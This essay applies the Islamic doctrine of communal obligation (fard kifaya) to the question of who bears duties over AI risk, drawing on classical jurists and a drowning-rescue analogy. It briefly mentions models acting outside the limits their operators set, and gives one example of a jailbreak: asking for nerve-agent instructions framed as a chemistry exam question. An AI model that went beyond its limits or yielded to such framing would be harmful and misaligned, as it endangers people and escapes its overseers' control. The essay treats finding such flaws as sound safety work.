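# Communal obligation (fard kifaya) as a model for shared duties over AI risk

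## What is a communal obligation, and why apply it to AI risk?

In Islamic law, a communal obligation (*fard kifaya*) is a duty that binds a whole community but lapses for the rest once enough members have performed it. An individual obligation (*fard ʿayn*), by contrast, is one that each person must perform personally. Muslim jurists have written about communal obligations for some twelve hundred years, mostly the duties to bury the dead, rescue abandoned children, wage war and maintain religious learning. The question of whether the same idea could help divide responsibility for the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) is much newer, and few people have worked on it.

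Prayer gives the clearest example of the two kinds of duty. An adult Muslim must pray five times a day, and nobody can do this on another's behalf. When a Muslim dies, by contrast, the local Muslims share a duty to wash the body, shroud it, pray over it and bury it. If ten out of a thousand do all this properly, the other 990 owe nothing more and have done no wrong by staying at home. If nobody does it, all of them are at fault.

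Jurists explained the difference by each duty's purpose. *Fard Kifayah* (Wahb 2021), an introduction for general Muslim readers, quotes a maxim of the thirteenth-century jurist Ibn Daqīq al-ʿĪd: a communal obligation aims at "attaining a benefit or preventing a harm", and it neither singles out particular people nor tests them. The daily prayer does test the person who owes it, so a substitute would defeat the point. At a funeral, it matters much more that the dead man receives the rites than who gives them. Tāj al-Dīn al-Subkī, a jurist of the following century, used the same idea to define a communal obligation as God's demand that something important be done, in religion or in worldly life, without specifying who must do it. The demand still has to apply to somebody, since an act needs an actor.

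*Kifaya* is Arabic for "sufficiency", and Zulfiqar's *Collective Duties (farḍ kifāya) in Islamic Law* translates *fard kifaya* literally as "sufficiency obligation". How many people are enough depends on the job. One member of a group can return a greeting for all of them, while an army needs many more. Jordan's General Iftaa' Department, the state body that issues religious rulings, gives rescue from drowning as an example in its guide *The Communal Obligation Al Wajib ala al Kifayah Forms and Rulings*. One rescuer may be enough, and once the person is safe, there is nothing left for anyone else to do.

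### The two-clause formula and its scriptural basis

Jurists passed the rule down in two clauses. The first is that if some people perform the duty, it falls away from the rest (*idhā qāma bihi al-baʿḍ saqaṭa ʿan al-bāqīn*), and its wording hardly varies. The second is that if nobody performs the duty, everyone is sinful. Zulfiqar notes that the wording of this clause varies more, but its meaning stays the same. The second clause makes the duty binding, because the first alone would be little more than a call for volunteers.

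Al-Shāfiʿī (d. 820) gave one of the earliest surviving statements of the rule in *The Epistle on Legal Theory* (2015 in English translation), the oldest surviving treatise on how to derive Islamic law from its sources. He probably did not invent the category. Zulfiqar infers from the way al-Shāfiʿī handles it that it was already in use.

Al-Shāfiʿī comes to the subject through a question about what religious knowledge people must have. He answers that every sane adult must know some things, such as that there are five prayers and a fast in Ramadan, and that theft and killing are unlawful. There are also detailed rules that are beyond the general public's reach. Not every specialist has to master these rules, but the specialists may not all neglect them. If enough specialists learn them, the others have done nothing wrong, and those who did the work earn the greater merit.

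When the questioner asks for proof, al-Shāfiʿī turns to the verses on jihad, which here means armed struggle. Several seem to require every able person to fight. He admits that this reading is possible, and that fighting would then be like prayer, which nobody can do for someone else. But he argues that not everyone has to go. Qur'an 4:95 ranks those who fight above those who sit at home, yet it promises both groups "the fairest reward". If the people at home were sinners, he reasons, they would deserve punishment rather than a reward. Qur'an 9:122 says that the believers should not all go out together, and that a party from each group should go, so that people may gain understanding in religion. He adds that the Prophet used to take some of his companions on a raid and leave others behind, and that even his cousin ʿAlī stayed back from the expedition to Tabūk.

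For the second clause, al-Shāfiʿī uses a verse that threatens severe punishment "if you do not come out". He applies the threat to a community from which nobody goes, because if some go, the community can still be said to have come out. He then applies both clauses to funerals and to returning greetings.

His wording of the second clause is narrower than the later formula. He doubts that any of "those able to do it" would escape sin, whereas later jurists often wrote that everyone is sinful. These groups may be nearly the same for a burial, since most adults can help to bury a neighbour, but they are very different for a task that only a few people have the skill to do.

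Jurists also cite Qur'an 3:104, which al-Shāfiʿī does not use in this chapter. It calls for a community "from you" that invites people to what is good and forbids what is wrong. Wahb explains that "from you" can mean part of the Muslim community, in which case the duty belongs to a group within it, or the whole community, in which case the duty belongs to everybody. Writers dispute this point throughout the later literature on who owes a communal obligation.

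None of these verses explicitly states the two-clause rule. Jurists inferred it, relying heavily on verses about war. Al-Shāfiʿī did not develop a theory of the category. According to Zulfiqar, for the next five centuries jurists discussed it mostly in manuals of applied law, under particular duties such as burial and rescue, and they treated it fully in works of legal theory only from the fourteenth century.

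### Sin and liability

A religious duty binds only a *mukallaf*, a person of legal capacity. This usually means someone who has come of age and is of sound mind, which is how al-Shāfiʿī describes those who must have the basic knowledge, so young children and the insane are excluded. *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* (AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues, 2026) also excludes AI systems, on the grounds that they lack sentience, will and moral agency. The duties and the blame belong to human beings, however independently a system seems to act. Whether a company could count as a mukallaf is less clear, and most of the organisations that build AI are companies.

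Classical jurists, as AbuTaleb and colleagues point out, distinguished sin from liability (*daman*) when a mukallaf does wrong. Sin is a matter between the person and God, while liability is a duty in this life to make good a loss. A person can incur either or both. Someone who stumbles and breaks a neighbour's jar owes its price but has not sinned, while someone who smashes it in a temper owes the price and has also sinned. A town that leaves a body unburied has sinned, though it is hard to say who has suffered a loss that money could repair.

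AbuTaleb and colleagues find a similar gap in modern law. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields online platforms from liability for most of what their users post. They argue that a platform may be legally protected and still bear considerable moral responsibility.

The formula for communal obligations is about sin. It defines when a community has failed before God, but it does not give an injured person a claim against anybody.

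### AI risk and the people behind a model

The AI systems at issue here are mostly large general-purpose models, which learn patterns from huge amounts of data and then produce text, computer code or images, or carry out tasks on a computer. "AI risk" covers the harm these systems may do. Among the harms already familiar, AbuTaleb and colleagues list entrenched bias, damage to public trust, lost livelihoods and the concentration of power. People who work on AI safety also worry about rarer but much larger harms, such as a model helping someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon, or acting outside the limits its operators set.

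Several groups of people stand between a model's training and its effects. A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) gathers the data, pays for the computing and runs the training. Its staff test the model and decide which safeguards to add. Outside auditors may test it too, usually with whatever access the developer allows. The developer then releases the model, either through a service it controls or by publishing the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) for others to download. A deployer, such as a bank or a software firm, builds a product on the model, and users put the product to use. Regulators write rules for some of these groups and investigate when something goes wrong.

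Along this chain, the people who know about a problem may not be the ones who can fix it. The developer can change the model but sees few of the situations in which people use it. The user sees one situation very well but cannot change the model. An auditor may know about a weakness and have no power to stop a release.

All this produces what is known as the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. Suppose a hospital website's AI assistant for booking appointments tells a man with chest pain that he can wait until Monday, and he has a heart attack on Sunday. The developer of the underlying model had warned against using it for urgent medical cases. The firm that built the assistant read the warning but assumed patients would only book appointments. An auditor had checked only how the product handled personal data,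 which was all the contract required. The regulator had classed it as office software. Hospital staff had seen the assistant give medical advice and assumed somebody had approved this. Each of them contributed to what happened but can point to somebody else who was better placed to prevent it.

### Why the category looks promising

An investigator who asks who caused the heart attack gets five partial answers. A communal obligation would start earlier, with a task: somebody has to find out what this assistant tells sick people before they use it. If enough people do that, the rest are free of the duty. If nobody does, everyone who could have done it is at fault, and their number does not erase the fault. Starting from a duty fits the concept's origin in Islamic law, which, on Zulfiqar's account, begins from what it requires of a person, whereas modern legal discussion tends to begin from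 rights.

Al-Shāfiʿī introduces the category with expert knowledge that most people cannot acquire but a community cannot do without, which is a closer match for AI than a funeral is. Most people today cannot examine a large model for dangerous abilities, and a duty on his pattern would not require them to. It would fall on those with the training and the access, who could divide the work among themselves but could not all neglect it. For some tasks, that group is small. According to AbuTaleb and colleagues, only a handful of firms, most of them American, train the largest models.

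Jurists have also extended the category, adding new acts such as the medical practice of cupping in the eleventh and twelfth centuries. Wahb's examples include farming, weaving and mathematics, and he suggests that fighting the Covid-19 pandemic could also count. Adding a duty to address a new technical hazard would not be unusual.

Applying communal obligation to AI risk also has obvious difficulties. Everyone can see when a burial is finished, but nobody can certify in the same way that an AI model is now safe. The religious texts cited for the duty address believers, and many of the people who build AI are not Muslims. Everyone may also prefer to leave a duty to someone else if anyone may perform it. AbuTaleb and colleagues say that competition among AI companies discourages restraint, and cite the retreat of Anthropic, a frontier developer, from safety constraints it had adopted unilaterally.

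Work applying communal obligation to AI is at an early stage. Even the older doctrine has had little attention in English, and Zulfiqar could find no separate entry for it in any edition of the *Encyclopedia of Islam*. AbuTaleb and colleagues wrote at length about Islamic ethics and AI in June 2026 but mention communal obligation only in passing, as a rule for setting priorities. They say that when resources are short, communal obligations generally outweigh individual ones. (Wahb reports that most legal theorists ranked them the other way round.) To decide who must answer for harm, AbuTaleb and colleagues use the law of liability instead. Muslim bodies have begun to issue statements on AI, but nobody seems to have published a developed theory that applies communal obligation to the chain of people behind a model. Applying the two-clause formula to the hospital's assistant, as above, is an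 inference from the old doctrine, not an established ruling.

The inference is useful only if the category passes two tests. First, it has to assign duties when many people are involved, turning "the community must see to this" into a task that a particular auditor or engineer knows is hers. Second, it has to leave individuals accountable. If a thousand people share a fault, each may feel very little of it, and a finding that everybody sinned is not enough for the man in the hospital example.

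## Who owes a communal obligation, and when is it discharged?

Suppose a man is drowning in a river and three people are standing on the bank. The first is a strong swimmer, the second cannot swim but has a long rope, and the third, an old man with a bad hip, can only call for help. All three are sane adults, so each is a mukallaf. If one of them gets the man out, the others owe nothing more. If he drowns while they watch, all three are sinful under the two-clause formula, apparently including the old man, who could not have pulled anybody out.

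The verdicts on these three people are inferences from jurists' more general rules about who owes a communal obligation and what discharges it.

### Does the duty bind everyone or only some?

Most legal theorists held that God addresses a communal obligation to every mukallaf, but a minority held that he addresses it to only some of them. Wahb attributes both views to legal theorists. Miqdadi (2026), in *The Communal Obligation (Al-Wajib 'ala al-Kifayah)*, a guide on the website of Jordan's Iftaa' Department, attributes the minority view to the Muʿtazila, an early school of rationalist theologians.

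The majority argue from the formula's second clause that everyone owes the act. If nobody acts, everyone is at fault, and people cannot be at fault for ignoring an order not addressed to them. The minority argue from the first clause that only some people owe it. If everyone owed the act, everyone would have to perform it to discharge the obligation, as with prayer. Since performance by a few is enough, they conclude that God must have addressed the order to only a few.

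Al-Ghazālī (d. 1111) objected that nobody can obey an order to an unnamed "someone", because nobody can tell whether he is the person meant. The thirteenth-century jurist al-Qarāfī added that when the duty binds everyone from the start, each person has a motive to act, if only to escape punishment. Some of the majority also pointed out that the Qur'an's commands to fight are in the plural, and took a plural command to cover everyone able to obey it.

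Al-Ghazālī's objection is hard to answer. If the duty is only that someone must save him, the swimmer has no reason to think that it falls on her. The majority do have to explain how one person's act can end another person's duty, but ordinary debts work this way. If a woman's brother pays off her loan, she owes the bank nothing. The purpose of the debt was to get the money repaid rather than to test her character, and Ibn Daqīq al-ʿĪd described communal obligations in the same way.

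As some jurists and Muʿtazili theologians state the minority view, nobody in particular is bound unless the others fail to act. On the majority view, everyone is bound unless others act. The two views give the same result as long as people know what the others are doing, but they differ when somebody does not know.

Miqdadi credits Ibn Qudāma (d. 1223) with the example of a man who learns that a neighbour has died but is unsure whether anyone has washed and shrouded the body. On the majority view, he must find out, because he has a duty and doubt alone cannot cancel it. On the minority view, he need not check, because the command was not aimed directly at him. Similarly, if the swimmer hears a cry from behind some trees and cannot tell whether anyone has gone in, she must look on the majority view but may walk on under the minority view.

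Miqdadi makes two objections to this example. The first is that communal obligations depend on reasonable belief, not doubt, so anyone who thinks it likely that nobody has acted must act. That is true, but it does not help the swimmer in the example, who has no idea whether anyone has acted. The second is that the minority view would encourage apathy, because everybody would have an excuse for staying at home even though nobody could be confident of being outside the intended group. This objection concerns the view's effects and does not show that the view misreads God's command. Still, the purpose of a communal obligation is to get something done, so a reading that makes this less likely needs strong support from elsewhere.

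The dispute matters for AI because people there so often do not know what others have checked. If an engineer is building on another company's model and cannot tell whether anybody has tested it for a particular danger, the majority view would require her to ask. (This is an inference, since none of these jurists had software in mind.)

### Al-Shatibi on performing and enabling

In the *Muwafaqat*, a treatise on legal theory, the Granadan jurist al-Shatibi (d. 1388) avoided part of this dispute by giving each person a definite duty that depends on their abilities. According to an Arabic study of his view, *فرض الكفاية من منظور الإمام الشاطي* (2022), he held that a communal obligation is addressed to those who have the qualities the task requires and can achieve its benefit on behalf of the whole nation. Everyone else must enable them, cooperate with them and relieve their hardship.

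On the riverbank, the swimmer must go in. If the drowning man is close enough to catch the rope, the woman who has it must throw it, because she may be able to save him herself. If he is too far out, she should give the swimmer one end and hold the other. The old man must shout for help, and he should also point to where the man went under or do anything else that gives the swimmer a better chance.

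The majority view leads to a similar conclusion. Miqdadi explains that it requires people who can perform the duty to do so, and people who can't to urge others to perform it. But urging is less than enabling. If the old man shouts to the swimmer to attempt the rescue and does nothing more, he has urged her without giving her much help.

The two accounts also describe the old man's fault differently if he keeps quiet. On the majority account, he shared a duty to rescue, could not perform it, and then failed to urge those who could. On al-Shatibi's account, his only duty was the smaller one of urging those who could, and he neglected it. Al-Shatibi's account makes it easier to say what each person did wrong, which will matter when the duty concerns companies and officials with very different powers.

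IslamOnline's *من هو المكلفّ بالفرض الكفائي؟* ("Who is bound by the communal obligation?") argues that al-Shatibi's rule could be the basis for a general system of dividing responsibility, because it assigns duties by people's abilities, character and inclinations. It argues that other jurists' lists of particular circumstances in which a communal duty falls on a given person can't support such a system. Al-Shatibi saw differences in ability and inclination emerging as children are taught. One child is suited to scholarship, another to leadership, another to a trade that people need and another to fighting. He thought a pupil who takes to one branch of learning should be free to stay with it.

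IslamOnline is unclear about how demanding this rule is. It first suggests that having the right qualifications can bind a person even without a shortage of people to do the work, but it later applies the rule only where a need is still unmet. Under the first version, every strong swimmer might have to become a lifeguard, while under the second, they would owe this only while the river had too few lifeguards. The second version fits the doctrine much better. If a communal obligation still bound talented people after enough others had performed it, its first clause would not apply to them.

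The rule also has weak support. IslamOnline acknowledges that al-Shatibi gave no proof of it and offers its own. It argues that because God is just and people have different gifts, duties must take those gifts into account. This is a good reason not to ask the old man to swim, but it does not show that the swimmer must use her gift when somebody else already has the drowning man safely in a boat.

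IslamOnline notes that al-Shatibi did not mention wealth as a ground for binding a particular person, but other jurists placed several communal duties on the rich. If a Muslim dies too poor to pay for his own burial and has no relative who owed him maintenance, the well-off must pay. They must also ransom captives who cannot afford their own ransom. Jurists placed the duty to pay a Qur'an teacher's wages first on the pupil, then on whoever is responsible for maintaining the pupil, and then on the well-off.

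These rulings suggest that owning what a task requires can bind a person much as having the skill for it can. The woman on the bank cannot excuse herself by saying that only swimmers have a duty to rescue. A company with the computing power needed to examine a large model could be in her position, though this goes beyond the rulings.

### How far the circle reaches

According to IslamOnline, a communal obligation binds every mukallaf (legally accountable person) who has the knowledge and ability to fulfill it. In practice, jurists read both conditions broadly, so the duty to save a drowning person, for example, is not limited to the people on the bank.

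Wahb reports that some theorists held that when a communal obligation goes unmet, everyone who knew of the need and could have met it is responsible, however far away they were. A person who did not know may still be responsible if he was able to inquire. For example, a lifeguard who doesn't know about the drowning man because he switched off his radio is in a different position from a farmer two miles away who had no reason to look at the river. If the same reasoning held for AI, a developer that chose not to run a test could not plead ignorance of what the test would have found.

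Taken literally, though, the criterion of being able to inquire would include nearly everyone, since almost anyone could spend the day asking whether people were drowning somewhere. Distance partly limits who is obliged. Jurists of the Shafiʿi school discussed the need for a mufti, a scholar who gives non-binding legal opinions, within the distance at which travellers may shorten their prayers. For a judge, whose rulings can be enforced, they used a different distance, which Wahb relates to how far away a person can expect a cry for help to be answered. A town can use these distances to judge roughly when it can rely on its neighbour's scholar or judge and when it needs its own.

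Closeness can also set the order in which people must act. In Wahb's example of nursing, the duty falls first on the patient's close relatives, then on close friends, then on neighbours and finally on the rest of the community. If the nearest people cannot cope, the duty can extend from a neighbourhood to a city, a country and eventually "all lands". Wahb thinks modern communications have made distance less important. A small Muslim community without resources may be able to pass a duty to a larger one that can help from far away.

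Most of this widening would come too late for the drowning man, because the next village could not reach him in time even if somebody telephoned. But it could help with a slower problem. If the river floods every spring and the local people cannot afford a rescue boat, the next village has the time and the means to help them buy one.

Lack of skill limits who must perform the duty, but according to IslamOnline, jurists agreed that a person must acquire any knowledge needed to perform an obligation. It also quotes al-Samʿānī, who held that if only one person in a district has the sound senses and good mind needed to study religious law, he must study it. The duty falls on him because the district needs a scholar.

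So a community may be at fault for having nobody competent when the need arises. If people live beside a fast river and none of them learns to swim, they have arguably neglected a duty long before anyone falls in, even though no one can blame the old man for his hip.

### The ruler's part

Other duties need an organiser, and jurists gave the ruler that job for the duty to fight. Zulfiqar (2017), in *Jurisdiction over Jihad*, explains that early Muslim states had no standing armies and relied on this communal duty to support their wars. People across society shared the duty, but the state regulated it, and individuals could not decide alone when the community was at war.

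IslamOnline separates duties within one person's power from those beyond it. It says the state and civil institutions must work together on the second kind, and the state should set up a body to manage, organise and supervise the work. This is a modern proposal, and the article does not trace it to a classical ruling. But the older rules on money already give public funds a similar role. The rich must support the needy when there is no public treasury, or when the obligatory alms (*zakat*) are too little to meet the need.

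These duties still applied where there was no ruler. According to Wahb, jurists expected Muslims to fill public offices themselves where no Muslim authority did so. In the fifteenth century, Ibn al-Humām wrote that Muslims in places such as Cordoba and Valencia, where non-Muslims had taken power, should appoint a ruler and a judge as well as they could. In the nineteenth century, Ibn ʿĀbidīn accepted that a judge could be appointed by the approval of the Muslim community. Wahb stresses that these rulings were for particular circumstances and were not intended to replace the law of the land.

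A ruler can organise a communal obligation without becoming the only one who owes it. When a town pays a lifeguard to watch the river, passers-by can normally leave rescues to her, but if the town abolishes her post, anyone on the bank who sees a man drowning is again obliged to help. By a similar argument, a country's lack of an AI regulator would not free everyone else from the obligation.

### How much performance is enough?

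Miqdadi quotes a definition from the jurist al-Āmidī under which the duty lapses if even one person performs it. But one person cannot be enough for every task. Wahb mentions al-Suyūṭī's remark that a locality sometimes needs more than one mufti, so the number required can rise as a town grows.

An inadequate attempt does not discharge the duty. According to IslamOnline, it is agreed that if a person performs the duty badly or does not achieve enough, the obligation falls on the next nearest person. If the swimmer reaches the man but cannot pull him back against the current, the woman with the rope must act, even if she had reasonably left the rescue to the swimmer until then.

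The swimmer has done nothing wrong if she did what she could. IslamOnline cites Qur'an 2:286, which says that God does not burden a soul beyond its capacity. But her effort does not excuse the other two, who remain obligated until the man is safe or they too can do no more for him. The same might apply to a weak safety test. An auditor who used the best method she had may be blameless, but if her test could not have found the danger, others who can look for it still have to.

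Al-Māwardī, an eleventh-century jurist, considered the harder case of a *fāsiq*, a person known for impiety, who studies religious law. As Wahb explains, the communal duty to seek knowledge applies to this man, but his studies do not free the community from it. People must reject his legal opinions, so a town with no other scholar still lacks a scholar whose rulings it can follow. His impiety does not excuse him from the duty, because he was always obliged to give up his sins and could then have done the work properly.

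This rule does not fully apply to a rescue, because an impious swimmer can save a man as well as a pious one. Al-Māwardī's point is about work that is useful only if others can rely on it, and calling for help is closer to that kind of work. If the old man has raised false alarms every week for a year, people may ignore him. He must still shout, since he can do nothing else, but his shouting does not discharge the obligation for the other two.

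Much AI safety work also depends on trust. An auditor's report is of little use if the public has good reason to think the developer bought the conclusion. By analogy with the impious scholar, such an auditor would still owe honest work, but her report would not free anyone else from the duty to examine the model. Al-Māwardī was writing about the religious standing of scholars, so the analogy supports the general structure of this argument but no particular rule about auditors.

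Jurists even asked whether the performer had to be human. Wahb reports that al-Shīrāzī discussed whether angels or jinn (beings made of fire, in Islamic belief) could discharge a communal obligation for people. The question had a basis in tradition, because angels were said to have washed the body of Ḥanẓala, a companion of the Prophet who died in battle. Someone might now ask the same about software that tests other software. An AI system is not a mukallaf and owes nothing, but that does not settle whether its work could be enough to free those who do. For a rescue, it is difficult to see what would remain to be done if a machine pulled the man out. Where the task involves judgement that others must trust, al-Māwardī's case gives more reason for doubt. (Whether non-Muslims can owe the duty is a separate question.)

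### What people may believe about the others

Jurists required only *ghalabat al-ẓann*, a preponderant belief, which Wahb describes as a strong supposition that somebody has performed the duty. The swimmer can therefore go home without proof that the man is safe. Miqdadi defends this standard by arguing that requiring certainty would impose immense hardship. A person who needed certainty would have to keep checking whether others had acted.

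Al-Isnawī, a jurist of the fourteenth century, drew the consequence that the duty follows each person's reasonable belief. Suppose the swimmer and the woman with the rope have gone to opposite sides of a small island and cannot see each other or the man. Al-Isnawī's rules would then give these results:

| The swimmer believes | The woman with the rope believes | Who must act |
| --- | --- | --- |
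| The woman has rescued him | The swimmer has rescued him | Neither |
| Nobody has rescued him | Nobody has rescued him | Both, and each sins if she does nothing |
| The woman has rescued him | Nobody has rescued him | The woman with the rope |

In the first row, the man may drown without anybody trying to save him, and neither woman has sinned. Al-Qarāfī accepted this result, writing that if two groups each reasonably assume the other has performed the duty, it drops from both. The second clause of the formula is therefore too broad as people usually quote it. When nobody acts, the blame falls on those who could have acted and had no good reason to think someone else had done so.

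Miqdadi rules out feigned ignorance, but he does not say how much evidence a person needs that others are meeting the duty. If the swimmer saw a boat beside the man and heard someone shout that they had him, she can go home. But if she only saw a crowd on the far bank and supposed that one of them was bound to jump in, she would be guessing about what someone will do. Miqdadi and Wahb state the rule in terms of whether others have performed the duty or are performing it. On a strict reading, expecting somebody to deal with it later would not free anyone.

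The same distinction could apply to a company that wants to use an AI model. It may have read a credible report of tests on that version of the model for the danger it is worried about, or it may only assume that a large developer must have tested for such an obvious problem. That assumption might well be true, but the company has done very little to justify it and could often find out by asking.

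### When the duty falls on a particular person

According to Wahb, scholars agree that a communal obligation becomes an individual one when only one person is available to perform it. If the swimmer is alone with the drowning man, saving him is her individual duty, just as her prayers are. Miqdadi gives the example of the only doctor in a remote village. The rule also covers groups. Miqdadi cites a passage from al-Ṭūfī in which the duty to fight binds each capable person if the necessary force cannot be raised without them. Similarly, if it takes two people to haul in the rope and only two on the bank are strong enough, both are bound to help.

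Belief can have the same effect. IslamOnline lists as an agreed case that the duty becomes individual for a mukallaf who thinks that nobody else has performed it. This can happen even when many people are capable of performing it. If ten swimmers are on the bank and one sees that the other nine are standing still, she has to go in, and so does each of the others who notices the same thing.

Ibn Ḥajar al-Haytamī, a sixteenth-century jurist, held that performing a duty while it is still communal is better than performing it after it has become individual. Wahb cites him when asking whether Muslim communities should meet their needs before those needs become urgent, and adds that the ranking is counter-intuitive because an individual obligation sounds weightier.

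The duty to fight was normally communal, Zulfiqar writes, but in the classic emergency, an enemy attack on a town, all the inhabitants had to take part in the defence. Such changes were temporary. In theory, the state also lost its oversight, because a duty that every person must perform is no longer a shared responsibility for the state to distribute.

Zulfiqar's extreme example is ʿAbdallāh ʿAzzām, a preacher who recruited foreign fighters for the war against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan during the 1980s. ʿAzzām claimed that if disbelievers came even an inch towards Muslim land, fighting became an individual obligation for every Muslim in the world. He reportedly recruited between 16,000 and 20,000 men from twenty countries. Zulfiqar found only one premodern reference to such a broad duty, in which the twelfth-century jurist al-Māzirī reported the view of unnamed others. Zulfiqar argues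 that ʿAzzām turned a local and temporary exception into a permanent rule, and so helped armed groups claim an authority over violence that had belonged to the state.

That history is a reason to be cautious about declaring emergencies. If someone announced that AI was now so dangerous that every individual had to act against it, people might feel entitled to decide for themselves what action was necessary, including breaking into a company's computers. Under the older, narrower rule, the attack had to be real, the duty fell first on the people of the town, and it became communal again afterwards.

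Appointment is a less settled route to individual duty than attack or scarcity. IslamOnline lists a request to perform the duty among the disputed routes, without setting out the arguments. In favor of counting appointment, if the mayor points at the swimmer and tells her to go in, everybody else has a reason to stand back, so her refusal would leave the man worse off than if the mayor had said nothing. But if three equally good swimmers are standing beside her, she could fairly ask why the mayor's choice should settle what she owes God. A paid lifeguard is an easier case, because she agreed to do the job and also owes it under her contract.

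The article also includes a story that illustrates appointment, although it uses the story to make a point about talent. The Prophet told his companion Zayd ibn Thābit to learn the language of the Jews. Zayd learned it in half a month and became his translator. The community needed an interpreter, and the Prophet's instruction settled who had to become one.

Jurists also disagreed about whether a person who has begun a communal duty must finish it. Miqdadi sorts the cases by what would happen if the person stopped. A soldier in the battle line may not retreat, because his flight would break the others' morale. The duty has become individual for him. On the stronger opinion, someone who has joined a funeral prayer must also finish it out of respect for the dead, although the duty does not become individual if others are there to pray. A student may normally give up a subject. Al-ʿAṭṭār, an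 Egyptian scholar who died in the 1830s, explained that each topic in a course of study stands on its own, unlike the parts of a prayer. What the student has learned remains useful if she stops, and someone else can learn the rest.

Miqdadi counts saving a life among the strict cases, so the swimmer should not turn back halfway because the water is cold. There is another reason, which he does not give. Once she dived in, the others could reasonably believe that she would attempt the rescue, so the woman with the rope may have put it down and the old man may have stopped shouting. If the swimmer quits without telling them, the drowning man may be worse off than if she had stayed on the bank. She may turn back if she is about to drown too, since nobody owes what is beyond their ability, but even then she should shout to the woman with the rope if she can.

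Outside such emergencies, Wahb says, scholars avoided a universal rule and instead looked at how great the need was and how practical it was to meet. He asks what would follow if a Muslim student began training that her community needed and was then not allowed to withdraw. The community might then acquire a duty to help her finish.

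## Which parts of AI safety can some people provide for everyone?

The rules about who must act, and when they may stop, apply only if the task is a communal obligation. AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, did not exist when jurists drew up their lists of these obligations. It also includes many tasks, and an outsider can do only some of them on a developer's behalf. For example, an outsider can look for a dangerous flaw in a developer's model but cannot refuse to release the model for the developer.

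### What makes a task a communal obligation?

Al-Ghazālī defined a communal obligation as any important religious matter that the law requires without requiring a particular person to do it. Ibn Daqīq al-ʿĪd's maxim about benefit and harm and al-Subkī's mention of worldly matters came later, but al-Ghazālī already included worldly work. Wahb reports that al-Ghazālī sorted communal obligations by whether their benefit was religious, worldly or both.

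To be a communal obligation, a task has to be important, it has to do some good or prevent some harm, and it must not matter who does it. Suppose a popular AI model will explain how to make a nerve agent if the user presents the request as a chemistry exam. Discovering this flaw seems to qualify, because many people could die if nobody notices it, and the discovery is worth the same whether a university, a government laboratory or a rival company makes it, as long as others can check it.

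Importance is the hardest of these conditions to apply. Wahb explains that jurists used the word *muhimm* ("important") to signal a paramount need and suggest the human motives behind the act. But people disagree about how much they need protection from AI, especially from disasters that have never happened. The definitions set no minimum likelihood at which somebody has to prevent a harm. AbuTaleb and colleagues rank definite harms above speculative benefits when they discuss which AI problems to take up first, but that ranking doesn't settle how much a speculative harm should count.

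Wahb notes that some scholars, including al-Qarāfī, also recognised communal acts that are recommended but not obligatory. For example, when someone in a group sneezes, one person can ask God's mercy on him on behalf of everyone. Some AI safety work may be like this, so that it is good if somebody does it but nobody is at fault if it never gets done.

### How the list grew

In *The Revival of the Religious Sciences*, al-Ghazālī counted the branches of knowledge necessary for worldly life as communal obligations. He named medicine, which keeps people alive, and arithmetic, which they need for trade and dividing estates. He also included basic crafts such as farming, weaving and tailoring, and warned that a town with nobody to perform cupping would soon face ruin. He considered deep study of the finer points of arithmetic or medicine a merit, but not an obligation.

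By the same reasoning, a society that relies on AI models in its hospitals and power stations needs some people who can tell when a model is dangerous, but it does not need every research paper they might write.

In Wahb's broader, modern version, Muslims have a communal obligation to study any discipline needed to protect religion, life, intellect, progeny or wealth. A modern study, *The Collective Duty and its Importance in Building Community*, treats economic development, including advanced technology in industry, as a collective duty. Work that stops a model from helping to make a nerve agent protects life, so it would fit easily under either account.

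Many other things would also count as communal obligations. Wahb's examples include learning early Arabic poetry, because people need it to understand the Qur'an properly. The jurist al-Bājī even argued that each locality needs saints, so it was a communal obligation for somebody to reach that level of self-discipline.

Zulfiqar found that premodern jurists left no general rule for deciding which duties are communal obligations. The definitions describe what these obligations have in common, but they do not settle disagreements about whether something is important enough to count. Nobody can therefore exclude AI safety merely because it is new, or show that it belongs by applying a formula. Its supporters have to argue that a particular task resembles an accepted communal obligation. For example, testing a model for dangerous advice resembles medicine because both protect life.

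Politics also affected which duties jurists added. According to Boston College, where Zulfiqar teaches, his forthcoming book, *Duties to the Collective*, is about how medieval jurists used communal obligations to promote cohesion while the Abbasid caliphate was in crisis. A Stanford Law School notice for a draft chapter on the subject dates the expansion of these duties to between the mid-tenth and mid-thirteenth centuries and links it to the empire's breakup. If this is right, jurists lengthened the list partly to hold a divided society together. The additions may still be justified, but this history is a reason to ask what else someone proposing a new duty might want. For example, a government that declared AI safety a communal obligation might also be claiming the power to organise it.

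A long list also makes it harder to decide what to do first. Wahb describes Muslim organisations that each treat their own cause as the most urgent, and AI safety would have to compete with schools, poor relief and the environment. Al-Ghazālī complained that some communities had more jurists than they needed but no Muslim physicians. A community today could make a similar mistake with AI if it had dozens of people writing ethical principles and nobody who could test a model.

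### What Muslim bodies have said about AI

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) came out of a council meeting in Doha that May. The Academy is the body of jurists attached to the Organization of Islamic Cooperation, an association of mostly Muslim-majority states. It ruled that developing and using AI is permissible by default, subject to six conditions:

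- its purpose, use, funding and outcomes must be lawful
- it must bring benefit and prevent harm
- it must not insult beliefs, religions or religious symbols
- it must protect information and preserve public and private rights and freedoms
- it must not threaten the security of individuals, societies or nations
- people must use it honestly and transparently, with proper documentation.

The Academy did not call any AI task a communal obligation. Its second condition is very close to Ibn Daqīq al-ʿĪd's wording, but he was explaining a duty, while the Academy was limiting a permission. A company that wants to build a model can learn from the ruling what it must avoid, but the ruling does not explicitly require outsiders who could check the company's work to do so.

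The condition on security arguably implies the duty, because nobody can comply with the condition without finding out whether a system is dangerous. This is a good argument for making the company investigate its own system. The Academy did not go further and say that the rest of the community must investigate if the company does not. It recommended a study of whether AI should have legal personality, as well as specialist symposiums on AI and its ethics.

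Before ruling, the council reviewed a charter from ICESCO, an intergovernmental body for education, science and culture in the Islamic world, and SDAIA, the Saudi data and AI authority. According to a note accompanying the published version, *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026), 53 ICESCO member countries approved the charter in March 2025. It has wide official support, but approving an ethics charter is different from ruling that a community sins if nobody tests its AI models.

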